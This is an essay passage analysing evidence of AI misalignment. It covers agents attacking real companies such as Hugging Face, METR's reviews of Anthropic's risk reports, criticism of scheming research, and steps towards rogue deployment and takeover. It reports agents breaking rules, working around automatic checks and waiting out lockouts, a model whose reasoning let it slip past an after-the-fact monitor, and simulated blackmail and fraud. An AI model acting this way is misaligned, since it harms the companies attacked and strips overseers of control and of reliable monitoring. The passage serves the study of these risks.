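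Monitoring can fail as well. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed Mythos 5 because the model's arguments led it to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards would have blocked the model. So the objection is a good reason to think current products are much safer than these tests suggest, but it doesn't show that the models are well aligned. It also provides little reassurance about the period before release, when companies have to test their most capable models and may not yet know what they can do.

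### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes long reports on the dangers of its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that the company has missed. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehaviour. A summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

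METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

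This reassurance is fragile. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, they will become less safe as they improve, and METR's own measurements show them improving very fast. The summer's incidents also support the reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods, since Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

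METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR says its own conclusions didn't change. METR isn't a detached judge either. Its founder, Barnes, used to work on alignment at OpenAI, and the organisation exists because people worry about dangers like these.

METR's other reviews reached similar conclusions. In October 2025, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models at the time was low. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's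 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR found too little evidence for Anthropic's confidence in the safety of its current models. This counts against the simplest version of the hype theory, because if Anthropic were exaggerating the danger of those models, METR should have found its warnings about them poorly supported. However, the most frightening warnings are about future models, which this finding does not cover.

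Readers can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted parts of the study of how far AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, and said much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

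### Criticism of research on scheming

Before the summer of 2026, most evidence of misaligned AI came from laboratory tests of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, compared this research to 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. Researchers had believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' prompts.

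Summerfield and colleagues saw similar mistakes in research on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no control condition, and described models with words meant for people, such as "want" and "pretend". They also lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Some tests practically invited bad behaviour, for instance by telling a model to achieve its goal at all costs.

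The later evidence answers part of this. Nobody designed the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic to provoke an attack on a real company, and the victims were real. Investigators counted how many agents took part, refused or considered reporting the attack, so the evidence goes beyond a few vivid stories. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript worked as controlled experiments, because researchers changed one part of the evidence and checked whether the model behaved differently.

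Some of the criticism still applies. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described new cases of models secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud, but these occurred in simulations, as did the earlier cases of blackmail. The warning against assuming what a model believes or intends was also sound, and it applies to innocent explanations as much as sinister ones. Anthropic later regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Those claims had made the incidents look less serious.

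The incidents also weren't clear examples of scheming. Agents cheated, acted recklessly and worked around automatic checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. The summer 2026 incidents are much better evidence that AI agents will break rules to complete a task than that they have secret goals of their own.

### From break-outs to extinction

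The attack on Hugging Face was probably a "deviation" on Apollo's scale. It was not strictly a loss of control, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them. Some of the agents that Hugging Face locked out waited for their access to return. To threaten humanity, AI systems would need to keep running after people tried to shut them down, obtain money and computing power, and have a reason to harm people and the means to do so on an enormous scale. METR (2026) judged that agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without the company's permission. That would be a first step towards threatening humanity, but most of the other steps would remain.

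Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse than the four incidents. When a search of n cases finds no example of something, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For incidents worse than these four, that is about one in 160 million transcripts. This estimate assumes that the search would have caught every case, but Anthropic's first search missed one. It also applies only to models and situations like those in the transcripts, so it is weak evidence about much more capable future models.

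Researchers could learn more from audits if they knew how often auditors catch misaligned models. A company could measure this by giving outside auditors several models, some of which it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 1% if auditors catch nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 5% if they catch half. Nobody yet knows how often auditors would catch misalignment that arises by accident, which may be harder to find than misalignment planted on purpose.

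In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is encouraging, but the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody can be sure how they would behave outside one. The fear of losing control will look less justified if later models stop and report an impossible task even when they have an easy workaround and no sign that anyone is testing them. It will look much more justified if agents start hiding their actions from people, or resist being shut down, while all the usual safeguards are on.
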